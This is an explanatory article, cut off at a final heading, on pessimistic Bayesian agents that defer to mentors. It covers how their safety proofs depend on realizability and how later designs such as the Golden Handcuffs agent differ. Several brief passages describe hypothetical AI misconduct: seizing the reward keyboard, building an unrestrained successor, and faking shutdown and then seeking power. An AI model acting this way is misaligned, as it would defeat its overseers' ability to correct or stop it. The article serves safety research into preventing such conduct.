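# Open-world novelty and realizability failure in Bayesian pessimistic agents

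## What is a pessimistic Bayesian agent, and what does it assume about the world?

A pessimistic Bayesian agent is a cautious decision-making program. It keeps a list of hypotheses about how its surroundings work, gives each one a probability, and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. To choose an action, it works out how badly each plan could go under any of the more probable hypotheses and picks the plan whose worst case is best. Sometimes it lets a mentor, a trusted person or program, choose the action instead.

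Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, defined an agent of this kind and proved that it is safe and useful under precise definitions of both terms. Their proofs assume realizability, which means that the agent's list of hypotheses includes a true description of the world. This assumption may be false in an open world, where the agent encounters kinds of situations that none of these hypotheses describe. In that case, it is unclear how much of the agent's caution remains.

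### World-models, priors and posteriors

The setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from a numerical score. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which in Cohen and Hutter's version is a number between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that takes any history and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. A world-model (or hypothesis) takes any history and action and gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.

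Cohen and Hutter's world-models can base predictions on the whole history, so they can contain rules such as "this machine works for its first ten thousand uses and then jams". Much of reinforcement learning assumes instead that the environment has a limited number of states and that only the current one affects what comes next. Cohen and Hutter drop that assumption because the same state hardly ever recurs in a complex environment.

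The agent's hypothesis class is the set of all world-models to which it gives nonzero probability. A world-model's prior is its probability before any evidence arrives, and the priors add up to one. After each step the agent applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each world-model's weight by the probability that model gave to what actually happened, then rescales the weights so that they again add up to one. These new weights are the posterior. For example, if two world-models both start at 0.5, and one gave the observation probability 0.9 while the other gave it 0.3, their posterior weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A world-model that gave probability zero to something that then happened gets weight zero. Because the rule only multiplies weights, no later evidence can raise a weight of zero, including one that was zero from the start.

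### Value, discounting and traps

To compare policies the agent needs one number for a whole future of rewards. That number is the value of a policy in a world-model from the present history onward:

V = (1 − γ) × the expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. This keeps the infinite sum finite and determines how far ahead the agent plans. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), here 100, is called the effective horizon, as in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021). The factor (1 − γ) in front of the sum only rescales the value to lie between 0 and 1, so a policy that earns 0.6 at every step has value 0.6.

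A trap is a state from which lost reward can never be recovered. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. An agent earns 1 at every step as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves to a second state and earns 0 forever, whatever it does. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in has no safe way to find out, because either action might lead to the trap.

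This is a problem for the usual measure of learning, regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy, such as the best possible policy or the mentor's. Kosoy points out that no algorithm can keep regret low in both environments without some prior knowledge. Most theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that there are no traps, or by letting the agent start afresh after each episode, but neither approach works for surgery or flying a spacecraft. Bolder exploration does not help either. As Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, an agent that is sure to learn an optimal policy in a general environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including any it cannot recover from. This is why the agent has a mentor, who already knows enough to avoid the traps and can demonstrate what to do.

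### Planning against the worst plausible world-model

Cohen and Hutter's agent has a dial for caution, a number β between 0 and 1. At each step the agent does the following.

1. It ranks the world-models by posterior weight, heaviest first.
2. It goes down the ranking, adding world-models to a set until their combined weight is more than β. This is the pessimistic set.
3. For every policy, it finds the lowest value that the policy has in any world-model in the set.
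4. It selects the policy for which that lowest value is highest.

The pessimistic value is the highest worst-case value, which the selected policy attains. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic". When β is close to zero, the set usually contains only the most probable world-model, and the agent plans for that one. The agent repeats all four steps as the history grows, so world-models enter and leave the set as their weights change.

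Suppose a delivery robot can take its usual route or a shortcut through a yard that it has never entered. Its hypothesis class has four world-models, with invented numbers:

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of shortcut | Value of usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The yard is clear | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The yard is crowded | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The gate locks behind the robot | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
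| The robot is about to fail for good | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over all four world-models. The shortcut's average value is about 0.71 and the usual route's is 0.57, so the agent takes the shortcut. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.9 adds up the weights, starting with the largest, and stops after three world-models, when the total has gone from 0.50 to 0.80 to 0.95 and passed 0.9. Within that set, the shortcut's worst value is 0.1 and the usual route's is 0.6, so the agent takes the usual route. The fourth world-model is not in the set and has no influence on this choice.

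Cohen and Hutter adapted this rule from an earlier optimistic agent, which plans for the best world-model in a set to encourage exploration. Planning for the worst one discourages exploration. When the agent has seen enough evidence that the plausible world-models agree, the worst of them is not much worse than the others, so the agent loses little by being pessimistic. The models can still disagree about an action that nobody has tried, and the agent then judges that action by the lowest estimate.

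Their motivating example, an informal argument and not a proof, concerns an agent running on a computer in Oxford, with operators who type in its rewards. Two world-models fit everything the agent has seen. In one, reward depends on how satisfied the operators are. In the other, it depends on which keys someone presses on a particular keyboard. The models predict different rewards for a plan to seize the keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by testing the plan. A pessimistic agent with both world-models in its set cannot rate the plan higher than the satisfaction model does, and that rating is presumably low.

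The agent is an idealization, which Cohen and Hutter present as something for practical systems to approximate. Their own approximation algorithm looks only a limited number of steps ahead, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and an allowed error of 0.01, that still means 459 steps. With two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, the number of futures to examine has more than 400 digits.

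### When the agent defers to the mentor

A deferral, or query, is a step at which the agent lets the mentor choose the action. To decide when to defer, the agent keeps a second set of hypotheses about the mentor. Each hypothesis, or mentor-model, is a policy, meaning a rule for what the mentor would do after any history. Mentor-models also have prior weights, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule using only the steps at which the mentor acted.

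There are two conditions for deferral, and either is enough.

**The mentor might do much better.** The agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, each with probability equal to its posterior weight (this is called Thompson sampling). It then computes the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model. The agent defers if this value exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a fresh positive random number, for instance one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2.

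In the robot's case Y is 0.6. If the draw gives X = 0.8, the agent defers only when Z is below 0.2, which has a probability of one in ten. A larger gap between what the mentor might earn and what the agent can count on makes a query more likely. The draw comes from the whole posterior, including world-models too improbable for the pessimistic set, so the agent can learn things from the mentor's demonstrations that its own caution would keep it from trying.

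If Y = 0, the agent defers with certainty. Cohen and Hutter call this the zero condition. The condition holds when, for every policy, some world-model in the pessimistic set predicts no reward from then on. In the robot's case, raising β from 0.9 to 0.96 adds the fourth world-model to the set. Both routes then have a worst case of zero, so the robot hands over to its mentor.

To keep this from continuing forever, Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's actual rewards never fall below some small positive number. The class still includes world-models that predict zero reward. In a forum post that shares the paper's title, Cohen adds that if the designers violated this assumption, the results about the agent's performance would fail but the results about its safety would still hold.

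Both conditions use only values the agent computes from its own hypotheses, and neither separately tests whether a situation is unfamiliar. If all the world-models in the pessimistic set give an unfamiliar situation a high value, the zero condition does not trigger a query, and the comparison with the mentor may not either.

### Realizability

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) define realizability as the assumption that the prior assigns at least some probability to the environment that generates the observations. In the terms above, the true environment is one of the world-models in the hypothesis class and has a prior weight above zero. When this is false, the agent's hypothesis class is misspecified.

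The assumption requires very little prior weight on the true world-model, and one in a billion is enough. The requirement on the model itself is much stricter, because it must give the right probabilities after every history and every action, including those that never come up. A model that is right about nearly everything therefore doesn't count as the true one.

Cohen and Hutter also require the hypothesis class to be countable, meaning its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. Even if a countable class is infinite, every member can have a positive weight and the weights can still sum to one, as with a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Their main example is the class of semicomputable world-models, roughly all the probabilistic rules that a computer program can approximate ever more closely. They consider this class large enough to make the assumption innocuous.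 Game theorists call the same assumption a grain of truth, and it is harder to satisfy when the environment contains other learners.

Cohen's forum post lists only one assumption, that the true environment is in the class. The paper also assumes that the mentor's true policy is in the countable set of mentor-models. If the mentor is a person, some model in that set must give the exact probability of each action that person might take after any history.

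### New events and missing hypotheses

An agent can encounter new events even when realizability holds, because its hypothesis class can include many events that it has never encountered.

*Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014), a survey of how economists model the limits of what people conceive of, has an example that shows the difference between being unsure about a possibility and never having thought of it. A firm's shares are worth $100. The owner knows that a lawsuit might come and would lower the price by $20, while a potential buyer has never thought of a lawsuit. Suppose someone then sues the firm for the first time. The event is equally new to both, but the owner already had a hypothesis for it and only has to raise its probability, whereas the buyer has no such hypothesis.

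Whether a novelty is in-class or out-of-class depends on the agent who meets it. The lawsuit is in-class novelty for the owner, who has never met it before but has some hypothesis in the class that describes it. It is out-of-class novelty for the buyer, because no hypothesis in the buyer's class describes it correctly. Schipper's example also includes an innovation that would add $20 to the price. Only the buyer has considered this innovation, so it is in-class for the buyer and out-of-class for the owner.

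Schipper calls the owner's condition a lack of information and the buyer's a lack of conception. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) likewise distinguishes being uncertain of an event from being unaware of it. Out-of-class novelty is somewhat broader than unawareness. A buyer who had considered only lawsuits that cost nothing would be aware of lawsuits but would still have no correct hypothesis when an expensive one arrived.

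Being unaware of something is also not quite the same as giving it probability zero, as *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) explains. Asking a buyer whether she has considered a lawsuit gives her no reason to change her mind if she is certain there won't be one, but it may well make her rethink the price if she had never thought of it. The pessimistic agent can't benefit from such a question, because its hypothesis class is fixed at the outset and no step of the procedure above adds a world-model.

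The agent's caution depends on in-class novelty. The agent has never received a reward of zero and, by assumption, never will, but its class contains world-models that predict one, and these make an untried action look bad. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem also concerns novelty, in the form of unprecedented events. These are events, defined on the history of interaction, that have not yet happened, and they can be either kind of novelty.

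Other researchers use "novelty" for something closer to the out-of-class kind. SAIL-ON is a program on open-world novelty run by the American defense research agency DARPA. According to *NovPhy* (2023), which describes a testbed for physical reasoning, the program defines novelty as a situation that violates the assumptions in an agent's model of the world. The "unknown unknowns" in Cohen and Hutter's title are instead dangers that the designers do not know how to specify, but the agent's hypothesis class must still contain the true environment, with those dangers in it.

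## How does the original safety proof use that assumption?

In Cohen and Hutter's proofs, μ is the true environment and w(μ) is its prior weight, so realizability means that w(μ) > 0. Their main safety result is a bound with w(μ) in a denominator, so the guarantee weakens as w(μ) shrinks and disappears when w(μ) is zero.

### The guarantee

The result is their Theorem 11, "Probably Respecting Precedent". It concerns an event E, which is a set of histories that each end in an action. E happens when an action completes one of those histories. For the delivery robot, E might be "the robot drives through the yard gate". As long as E has never happened there is a precedent, and the theorem limits the probability that the agent is the one to break it:

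Probability that the agent never causes E for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

Here β is the agent's pessimism and c_E is a positive constant that depends on E. The guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime. The mentor may still cause E, and after that the agent is free to repeat it.

The designers do not have to define E. Cohen points out in a forum post that they need only an upper limit on how much computation it takes to recognize the event, and his example is "Everyone is probably about to be dead". The theorem also applies equally to harmful and harmless events. A catastrophe and a first trip along a better route are both unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave both to the mentor.

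The guarantee covers only the action that completes E. If E is a flood and the robot knocks a pipe today, causing the building to flood next month, the guarantee doesn't cover knocking the pipe. Cohen notes that "an action that eventually causes E with probability at least p" is itself an event, so the theorem can cover such actions, but recognizing them may take much more computation than recognizing E.

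### A world-model in which E ends all reward

The proof depends on a world-model called μ_E. After any history in which E has not happened, μ_E gives the same probabilities as μ. Once E has happened, it predicts a reward of zero at every step.

In the robot's case, μ_E matches the real world until the robot drives through the gate, and then the rewards stop forever. This model is false, since the yard may be harmless. But nothing the robot observes before it enters the yard can count against μ_E, because until then μ and μ_E give every observation the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor at each step, and their ratio stays at its prior value:

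c_E = w(μ_E) / w(μ)

If μ_E starts with a hundredth of the weight of μ, it still has a hundredth of that weight after a million steps without E. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives another example of such a pair, in which one theory predicts when harm occurs and the other predicts when a recording system registers harm. While the recording system works, the two theories make the same predictions, so further data does not favor the true one.

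Now suppose the posterior weight of μ_E is greater than 1 − β. The pessimistic set holds more than β of the total weight, so the models outside it hold less than 1 − β, and μ_E must be in the set. Any plan that begins by causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does not cause E. If another plan has a worst-case value above zero, the agent prefers that one. If no plan does, the zero condition holds and the mentor chooses the action.

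### Why the true model keeps enough weight

That argument works for a single step. For a lifetime guarantee, the weight of μ_E must stay above 1 − β at every step until E happens. This weight is always c_E times the weight of μ, so the weight of μ must stay above (1 − β)/c_E. It could fall that low by chance, because even a true model sometimes gives a low probability to what happens.

To limit this risk, Cohen and Hutter use a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Their martingale is 1 divided by the posterior weight of μ. Suppose μ and one rival each have weight 0.5, so that the quantity is 2. The next observation is a green or a red light, with these probabilities:

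| Observation | Probability under μ | Probability under the rival | New weight of μ | 1 / weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Red | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.125 | 8 |

A red light would greatly reduce the posterior weight on μ. But μ is the true environment, so red comes up only one time in ten, and the expected value of the quantity is still 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.

By Doob's martingale inequality, a martingale that is never negative has a probability of at most 1/k of ever reaching k times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If a share had more than a 1/k chance of reaching k times its purchase price, an investor could expect a profit by buying it and selling at that point, which is impossible if the expected price never rises. So the weight of μ has a probability of at most 1/k of ever falling to w(μ)/k. They also show that this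 limit is tight, so no general argument can improve on it.

The last step is to choose k so that w(μ)/k equals the danger level, (1 − β)/c_E. This gives k = c_E × w(μ)/(1 − β). The probability of failure is then at most 1/k, and subtracting 1/k from 1 gives the bound in the theorem.

The proof uses realizability twice. The martingale's expected value stays constant only because μ, the model whose weight the agent is tracking, is the true environment that generates the observations. The martingale also starts at 1/w(μ), which is finite only if w(μ) is above zero.

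### How close to 1 the pessimism must be

Suppose that w(μ) = 0.01 and c_E = 0.01. Their product, 0.0001, is the prior weight of μ_E. For 99% assurance, (1 − β)/0.0001 must be at most 0.01, so β must be at least 0.999999.

| β | Guaranteed probability that the agent never causes E first |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | none (the formula gives −99) |
| 0.9999 | 0 |
| 0.99999 | 90% |
| 0.999999 | 99% |
| 0.9999999 | 99.9% |

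An agent that is "99% pessimistic" thus has no guarantee in this example. It may still behave safely, since the formula gives only a lower limit. Cohen expects a much lower β to be enough to stop the agent from seizing the keyboard in the Oxford example.

The prior on the true environment has a similarly large effect. With β at 0.999999 and c_E at 0.01, the guarantee is 99% when w(μ) is 0.01, 90% when it is 0.001, and zero when it is 0.0001. For smaller values the formula gives a negative number, which carries no information. When w(μ) = 0, the formula is undefined, because c_E has w(μ) in its denominator. The theorem then gives no reason to think the agent won't cause E, though it doesn't imply that the agent will.

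Cohen adds that β has to be higher when E is more complex. Suppose the prior halves a world-model's weight for every extra bit in its program, and adding E to the program for μ takes 20 bits. Then c_E is about one in a million. With w(μ) still at 0.01, 99% assurance requires 1 − β to be about one in ten billion.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable β exists for each event separately, but no single β covers every event. The weights of all the world-models add up to one, so infinitely many different disaster models cannot all have weights above the same positive threshold. Designers who can't describe the event they fear may know that a high enough β exists but be unable to work out its value.

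High pessimism may also make the agent less useful. At β = 0.999999, the pessimistic set contains every world-model with a posterior weight of at least one in a million, including any in which all reward is about to stop. Cohen expects a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it starts acting for itself, and he is unsure how useful it would be at a level of β that is clearly safe. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, compares the method to impact measures, which discourage an agent from changing its surroundings too much. He doubts that a method that doesn't account for what people value can both rule out every catastrophe and remain useful enough to replace other techniques.

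### Can a period of mentor-led action help?

Cohen and Hutter consider the factor w(μ) less of a problem than it looks, because the mentor could choose the first N actions while the agent only watches and updates its weights. The agent would then use the resulting posterior as its prior, and they expect that in practice this posterior could give μ quite a large weight.

In the example above, raising w(μ) from 0.01 to 0.5 lowers the β needed for 99% assurance from 0.999999 to 0.99995. But the mentor-led period doesn't raise c_E, because μ and μ_E assign the same probabilities to everything before E. With c_E at 0.01, the required β stays at about 0.9999 or higher, however long the mentor is in charge.

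The weight of μ isn't guaranteed to approach 1, either. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior settles on the truth when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and show that it may not otherwise. A mentor's experience in an environment that depends on its whole history generally doesn't meet that condition. A careful mentor also avoids dangerous places, so world-models that differ only about those places predict what the agent sees equally well. If all the disaster versions of μ together start with as much weight as μ, then μ's weight can't rise above one half until something happens that μ and one of those versions predict differently.

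The reply also takes realizability for granted, since no amount of mentor-led action can raise a prior of zero.

### What the hypothesis class must contain

The safety proof requires the class to contain both the true environment and the disaster models, and the weights of the disaster models must not be negligible.

Suppose the robot's class has only two world-models, "the yard is clear" and "the yard is crowded", each with a weight of 0.5, and the yard really is clear. Realizability holds, but neither model predicts any harm behind the gate, so the robot may drive through without consulting its mentor, even at a β very close to 1. The protection against entering the yard comes from false world-models like μ_E, which this class does not have.

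μ_E would be enough even if μ were missing, since the two are identical until E happens. This makes the assumption only slightly easier to satisfy, because μ_E must still give exactly the right probabilities after every history in which E has not happened.

Cohen and Hutter use a closure condition to ensure that the model class contains the disaster models. For every world-model ν in the class and every event E that the theorem is to cover, the class must also contain the version of ν in which E ends all reward. They note that the proof works for any class with this property. Their own class meets the condition through limits on computation.

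This class contains every world-model that a program with access to random bits can simulate within a budget of time and memory that may grow with the number of steps, t. Realizability here means that some such program could simulate the true environment within that budget.

A program that simulates μ_E must simulate μ and also check at each step whether E has just happened. By step t it has made t checks. Cohen and Hutter therefore require that a check at step t take no more than the time budget divided by t, so that all the checks together fit within the budget. They also choose budgets for which the sum of two permitted running times is itself permitted. The program for μ_E then stays within the limits, so μ_E is in the class.

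For example, if the time budget is proportional to t², each check can take time proportional to t, which is roughly how long a program needs to read the history once. If the budget allows any power of t, it still does after dividing by t, so the theorem covers every event that a program can recognize in polynomial time.

If recognizing E takes longer than this, the class may not contain μ_E, and the proof then has no model that treats E as bad. Delayed disasters raise this problem because a program may recognize a flood easily but need a long simulation to work out that knocking a particular pipe will cause one. The theorem could then cover the flood but not the action that leads to it.

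Corollary 12, "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do", applies the theorem to the event that someone takes an action the mentor would never take. The mentor can't cause this event by definition, and the agent is unlikely to cause it before the mentor does, so the probability that it ever happens approaches zero as β approaches 1.

The corollary requires a program that can decide, within the budget, whether the mentor's probability of taking an action is exactly zero. That may be simple if the mentor is itself a short program. It is hard to see what a program that decides this would look like for a human mentor. People make mistakes, so they may have a tiny probability of taking almost any action, in which case the corollary would rule out very little.

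Another corollary shows that, with at least the probability given in Theorem 11, the pessimistic value of every plan is zero once E has happened, so the agent sees nothing to gain from causing E as a step toward later reward.

### Performance results

An agent that deferred to its mentor at every step would never break a precedent, but would be useless. Cohen and Hutter therefore prove that their agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and rarely defers. These proofs also assume realizability.

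The original safety proof relies on a lemma called Merging of Top Opinions. As the history grows, the predictions of every world-model in the pessimistic set converge to the true probabilities of what will happen under the agent's actual behavior. More precisely, the largest difference between a model's probability for a future event and the true probability, over all events and all models in the set, tends to zero with probability 1.

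The proof has three main steps:

- The posterior weight of each world-model settles toward some limit.
- Each world-model either comes to agree with the truth or has a weight that tends to zero.
- The limits of all the weights add up to one.

The last step shows that, even in an infinite class, the posterior weight cannot keep moving from one world-model to the next forever. Because the limits of the weights add up to one, the pessimistic set eventually contains only members of a fixed finite group, all of which agree with the truth in the long run.

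The first step of the proof, showing that the agent's posterior weights converge, requires realizability. It starts with the agent's overall forecast, which is the average of all its world-models weighted by their priors. If observations came from this forecast, the posterior weights would converge with probability 1. The same holds for real observations because the forecast gives every event at least w(μ) times its true probability, so any event with probability zero under the forecast also has a true probability of zero. If w(μ) is zero, this reasoning fails, and the weights might never converge.

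The lemma implies that the agent's pessimistic estimate of its own policy's value approaches the true value, which is positive because the real rewards are positive. The zero condition therefore occurs only finitely many times. The lemma does not make the world-models agree about actions the agent never takes, so μ_E can stay in the pessimistic set indefinitely and continue to discourage E.

Corollary 6 states that, in the limit, the agent's own policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's in the true environment. It follows from a more general theorem about any pair of a world-model and a mentor-model whose weights do not tend to zero. Suppose such a pair predicted infinitely often that the mentor would do better than the agent by some fixed margin. The random draw that governs deferral would continue to pick the pair with some minimum probability, so the agent would defer often enough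 to learn what happens when the mentor acts for the next k steps. Any advantage the mentor still had would have to come more than k steps later, and discounting limits it to γᵏ. For large enough k, this is smaller than the fixed margin, which is a contradiction.

Cohen and Hutter derive the corollary by applying this theorem to the true environment paired with the mentor's true policy. The martingale argument shows that both weights stay away from zero, but only if both priors were positive. The corollary therefore needs realizability for the mentor as well as the world.

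Corollary 7 is that the probability of the agent querying the mentor tends to zero. This is because the agent queries only when the predicted advantage of the mentor exceeds a positive random number, and in the limit, no pair of models that keeps its weight predicts that the mentor would do better. The proof uses the general theorem and the fact that the limits of the weights add up to one, so it too assumes realizability. The number of queries could still be infinite. For example, if the probability of a query at step t were 1/t, the expected total would grow without limit.

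All these performance results are asymptotic, so they don't say how long the agent will take to perform well, whereas the safety bound holds from the first step. Cohen and Hutter would have liked finite performance bounds, but traps rule out regret bounds in general environments. The agent could take a very long time to perform well. Ebtekar and Cohen, whose later agent has explicit rates and a tighter safety bound, point out that when the prior covers all computable environments, confidence in a claim about all future rewards can grow more slowly than any computable function.

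Cohen and Hutter also give an example in which raising β never turns the agent into a copy of its mentor. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 0.5. For every β, the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half with probability 1.

Let E be the event that an observer, who is comparing a fair coin with one slightly biased toward heads, becomes 99% sure that the coin is biased. E would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen eventually with the pessimistic agent. Yet by Theorem 11, an agent with β close enough to 1 will very probably not take the action that completes E. The mentor will most likely complete it instead, with an ordinary flip that lands on heads after the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer close to 99%.

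A mentor who would never cause a disaster alone might therefore complete one that the agent's actions had prepared. Ebtekar and Cohen list this as an open question for their own agent, because each of its mentors also has to act in situations that other policies created.

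## Do later cautious Bayesian designs still need it?

Later designs depend on realizability to different degrees. Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent needs it to perform well but not to be safe. The harm bound that Bengio and colleagues published in 2024 needs it for safety. The 2026 Scientist AI predictor also assumes it, and its safety theorem measures danger by a Bayesian posterior that may be wrong.

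### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent averages over all its world-models, weighted by their posterior probabilities, rather than using a pessimistic set, and follows the policy with the highest average value. It is cautious because some world-models predict rewards as low as −L, where L is a number the designers choose, even though true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent has learned to expect rewards near 1, a new plan can raise its reward only a little and might lower it a great deal, so the agent is in a similar position to an employee in "golden handcuffs", whose pay and benefits are too good to risk losing.

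A mentor takes over for one step whenever the best value the agent can predict is −1 or less. Suppose L = 99 and an action leads to a value of 1 or, with probability p, to a reward of −99 at every step from then on. The action's value is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−99) = 1 − 100p

At p = 1% the value is 0, and the agent may still act. At p = 2% the value is −1, so the mentor takes over if no other action looks better. In general the threshold is 2/(L + 1), so with L = 999, a 0.2% chance of the bad outcome is enough.

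Mentors also take over at random, so that the agent can learn strategies it wouldn't try alone. At step t, if no takeover is in progress, one starts with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts (ln t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps. Takeovers become rarer and longer, and the share of steps they occupy slowly tends to zero. With γ = 0.99, mentors choose about 70% of the actions near step one million, 26% near step one billion and 4% near step one trillion.

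There can be several mentors, and they need not recognize every catastrophic action. Ebtekar and Cohen require only that they know a safe one.

### Why good performance still needs the true environment

The performance theorem compares the agent with its best mentor, excluding any that the random draw almost never picks. For any small margin ε, the number of the first T steps at which this mentor would outperform the agent by at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). If a run becomes 1,000 times longer, T^(2/3) becomes only 100 times larger, so the share of such steps falls roughly tenfold.

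This result can hold even when there are traps, because it always compares the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's actual history. If an earlier action led into a trap, the mentor would earn little there too, so the agent's measured regret would be zero from then on. The safety theorem deals with keeping the agent out of traps.

The regret bound contains the factor ln(1/w_μ), where w_μ is the prior weight of the true environment μ. As in the 2020 proofs, the agent's averaged forecast gives every outcome at least w_μ times its true probability. Here, this implies that the expected sum, over all steps, of the squared differences between predicted and true probabilities is at most ln(1/w_μ).

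The same factor limits how often low predicted values trigger a deferral. As long as true rewards are never negative, the expected number of such steps is at most

L × ln(1/w_μ) / (1 − γ)

With L = 99, γ = 0.99 and w_μ = 0.01, the limit is about 46,000 steps. Because it depends on the logarithm of w_μ, a small prior weight loosens it much less than it loosens the bound in the 2020 safety theorem, which divides by w_μ itself. If the shortest description of the environment takes 1,000 bits and the prior halves with each bit, the limit is about 6.9 million steps. But if w_μ = 0, the logarithm is infinite and neither bound guarantees anything. The agent might then defer forever, or act on its own and do much worse than its mentors.

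### Stopping complexity as a measure of novelty

The safety theorem uses a measure of novelty called stopping complexity, which Ebtekar and Cohen take from earlier work in information theory. The stopping complexity of the present moment is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and halts exactly at that moment.

The delivery robot's first drive through the yard gate can be picked out by a short program, "halt when the robot first enters the gate", so that moment has low stopping complexity and therefore high novelty. To pick out an ordinary moment in the robot's 48,213th trip along the usual corridor, a program must include a long number. In general, the nth occurrence of an event E has a stopping complexity of at most about K(E) + K(n), where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognizes E and K(n) is the length of the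 shortest description of n. The gate becomes less novel with each visit because n takes more bits to describe.

The measure doesn't perfectly match the everyday idea of novelty. For example, a short program can halt when the history is exactly 2³⁰ bits long, so that moment has low stopping complexity even if nothing unusual has happened.

A related quantity, the stopping probability, is the chance that a program made of random bits halts exactly now. It is high when the stopping complexity is low. The stopping probabilities of all the moments in one history add up to less than 1, so only a limited number of moments can be highly novel.

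### The safety proof does not use the true environment

This theorem requires the agent's prior to cover every environment that a program can simulate, including those simulated by programs that use random bits and never finish their predictions. The prior gives shorter programs more weight. Ebtekar and Cohen's proof has four steps.

1. Take any program that has predicted the history so far, and any second program that halts exactly now. A short fixed instruction can combine them into a third: "predict as the first program does until the second one halts, then predict a reward of −L forever".
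2. The combined program is also in the prior. Its weight is the product of the weights of its two parts, times a fixed constant for the instruction.
3. Adding up all such combinations shows that the agent must give "−L forever from now on" a probability of at least the constant times the stopping probability.
4. If the stopping probability is high enough, the best predicted value is −1 or less, and a mentor acts.

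The same calculation applies to a history extended by one action. The agent acts for itself only when its best action has a value above −1, so it never chooses an action that would make the present moment too novel.

Neither μ nor w_μ appears in these steps. The paper includes μ among the world-models when it defines the agent, but only the performance results use that assumption. Ebtekar and Cohen describe the improvement over the 2020 theorem as removing a dependence on the environment's complexity. Their argument supports the stronger claim that the guarantee holds even if no world-model is correct.

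The 2020 proof tracked the weight of a single disaster model, built from the true environment. In the newer proof, every world-model has its own disaster versions. The disaster versions of the currently leading models keep a fixed share of the weight until the event happens, even if those leading models are wrong.

A class with only two world-models can show this. Suppose both are wrong about the yard, and L = 99. The designers give each model a twin with 1/49 of its weight. The twin makes the same predictions as its model until the robot enters the gate, and predicts −99 forever afterwards. Until the robot enters, the ratio of each twin's weight to its model's stays the same, so the twins together hold 1/50 of the posterior, or 2%. That lowers the value of entering to −1 or less, and the robot won't enter on its own. Neither model has to be true, although at least one must give the robot's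 observations a probability above zero. The designers have to name the gate in advance, whereas the universal prior has twins for every event that a program can recognize.

The theorem's main corollary is that if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), the agent never causes E until a mentor has done so. Ebtekar and Cohen give no value for the constant C. The guarantee holds with certainty, while the 2020 version held with high probability. A larger L extends the guarantee to repetitions of E. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the first 36 occurrences of E must all come from mentors.

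The required L is about a billion if K(E) is 20 and C is 10. The limit on safety deferrals is proportional to L, so with γ = 0.99 and w_μ = 0.01, the limit is about 490 billion steps.

### What the safety guarantee leaves out

Delayed disasters are harder to cover, as they were for the 2020 theorem. A program that recognizes "an action that will probably cause a flood next month" may have to contain a model of the real world. In that case, K(E) again depends on the environment's complexity, and it may be infinite if no program can simulate the environment.

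Slow changes are also a problem. Suppose the floor of a familiar corridor weakens over several years. Each trip looks like the last, and no short program identifies the trip on which the floor has become dangerous. If the robot's world-models don't include this kind of decay, they may predict a high reward until the floor collapses.

Ebtekar and Cohen discuss several other limitations:

- No program can compute the agent's decisions exactly. Cohen and Hutter's restriction to events that are quick to recognize would help, but the result would still be very slow. Neural networks may approximate this kind of prior, and if so, existing training methods might be adapted.
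- Like the 2020 agent, this one avoids good novelty as well as bad, so it won't reach an outcome that requires superhuman performance beyond all its mentors.
- Nobody has tested whether some value of L makes the agent both safe and useful enough for real tasks.
- The agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who takes over the original may have no power to stop the copy.

The design also has an incentive problem, because the agent plans as if it would never hand over control. An agent that plans as if its off switch did nothing has a similar problem. It has no direct reason to protect the switch, but if it learns that its operators would scrap it for ignoring the switch, it may pretend to shut down, and later seek power so that it no longer has to pretend. Ebtekar and Cohen expect, but don't prove, that their agent would be more robust, because its own predictions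 trigger the handover and the mentor can then redirect it or shut it down.

### What a Bayesian imitator predicts in a new situation

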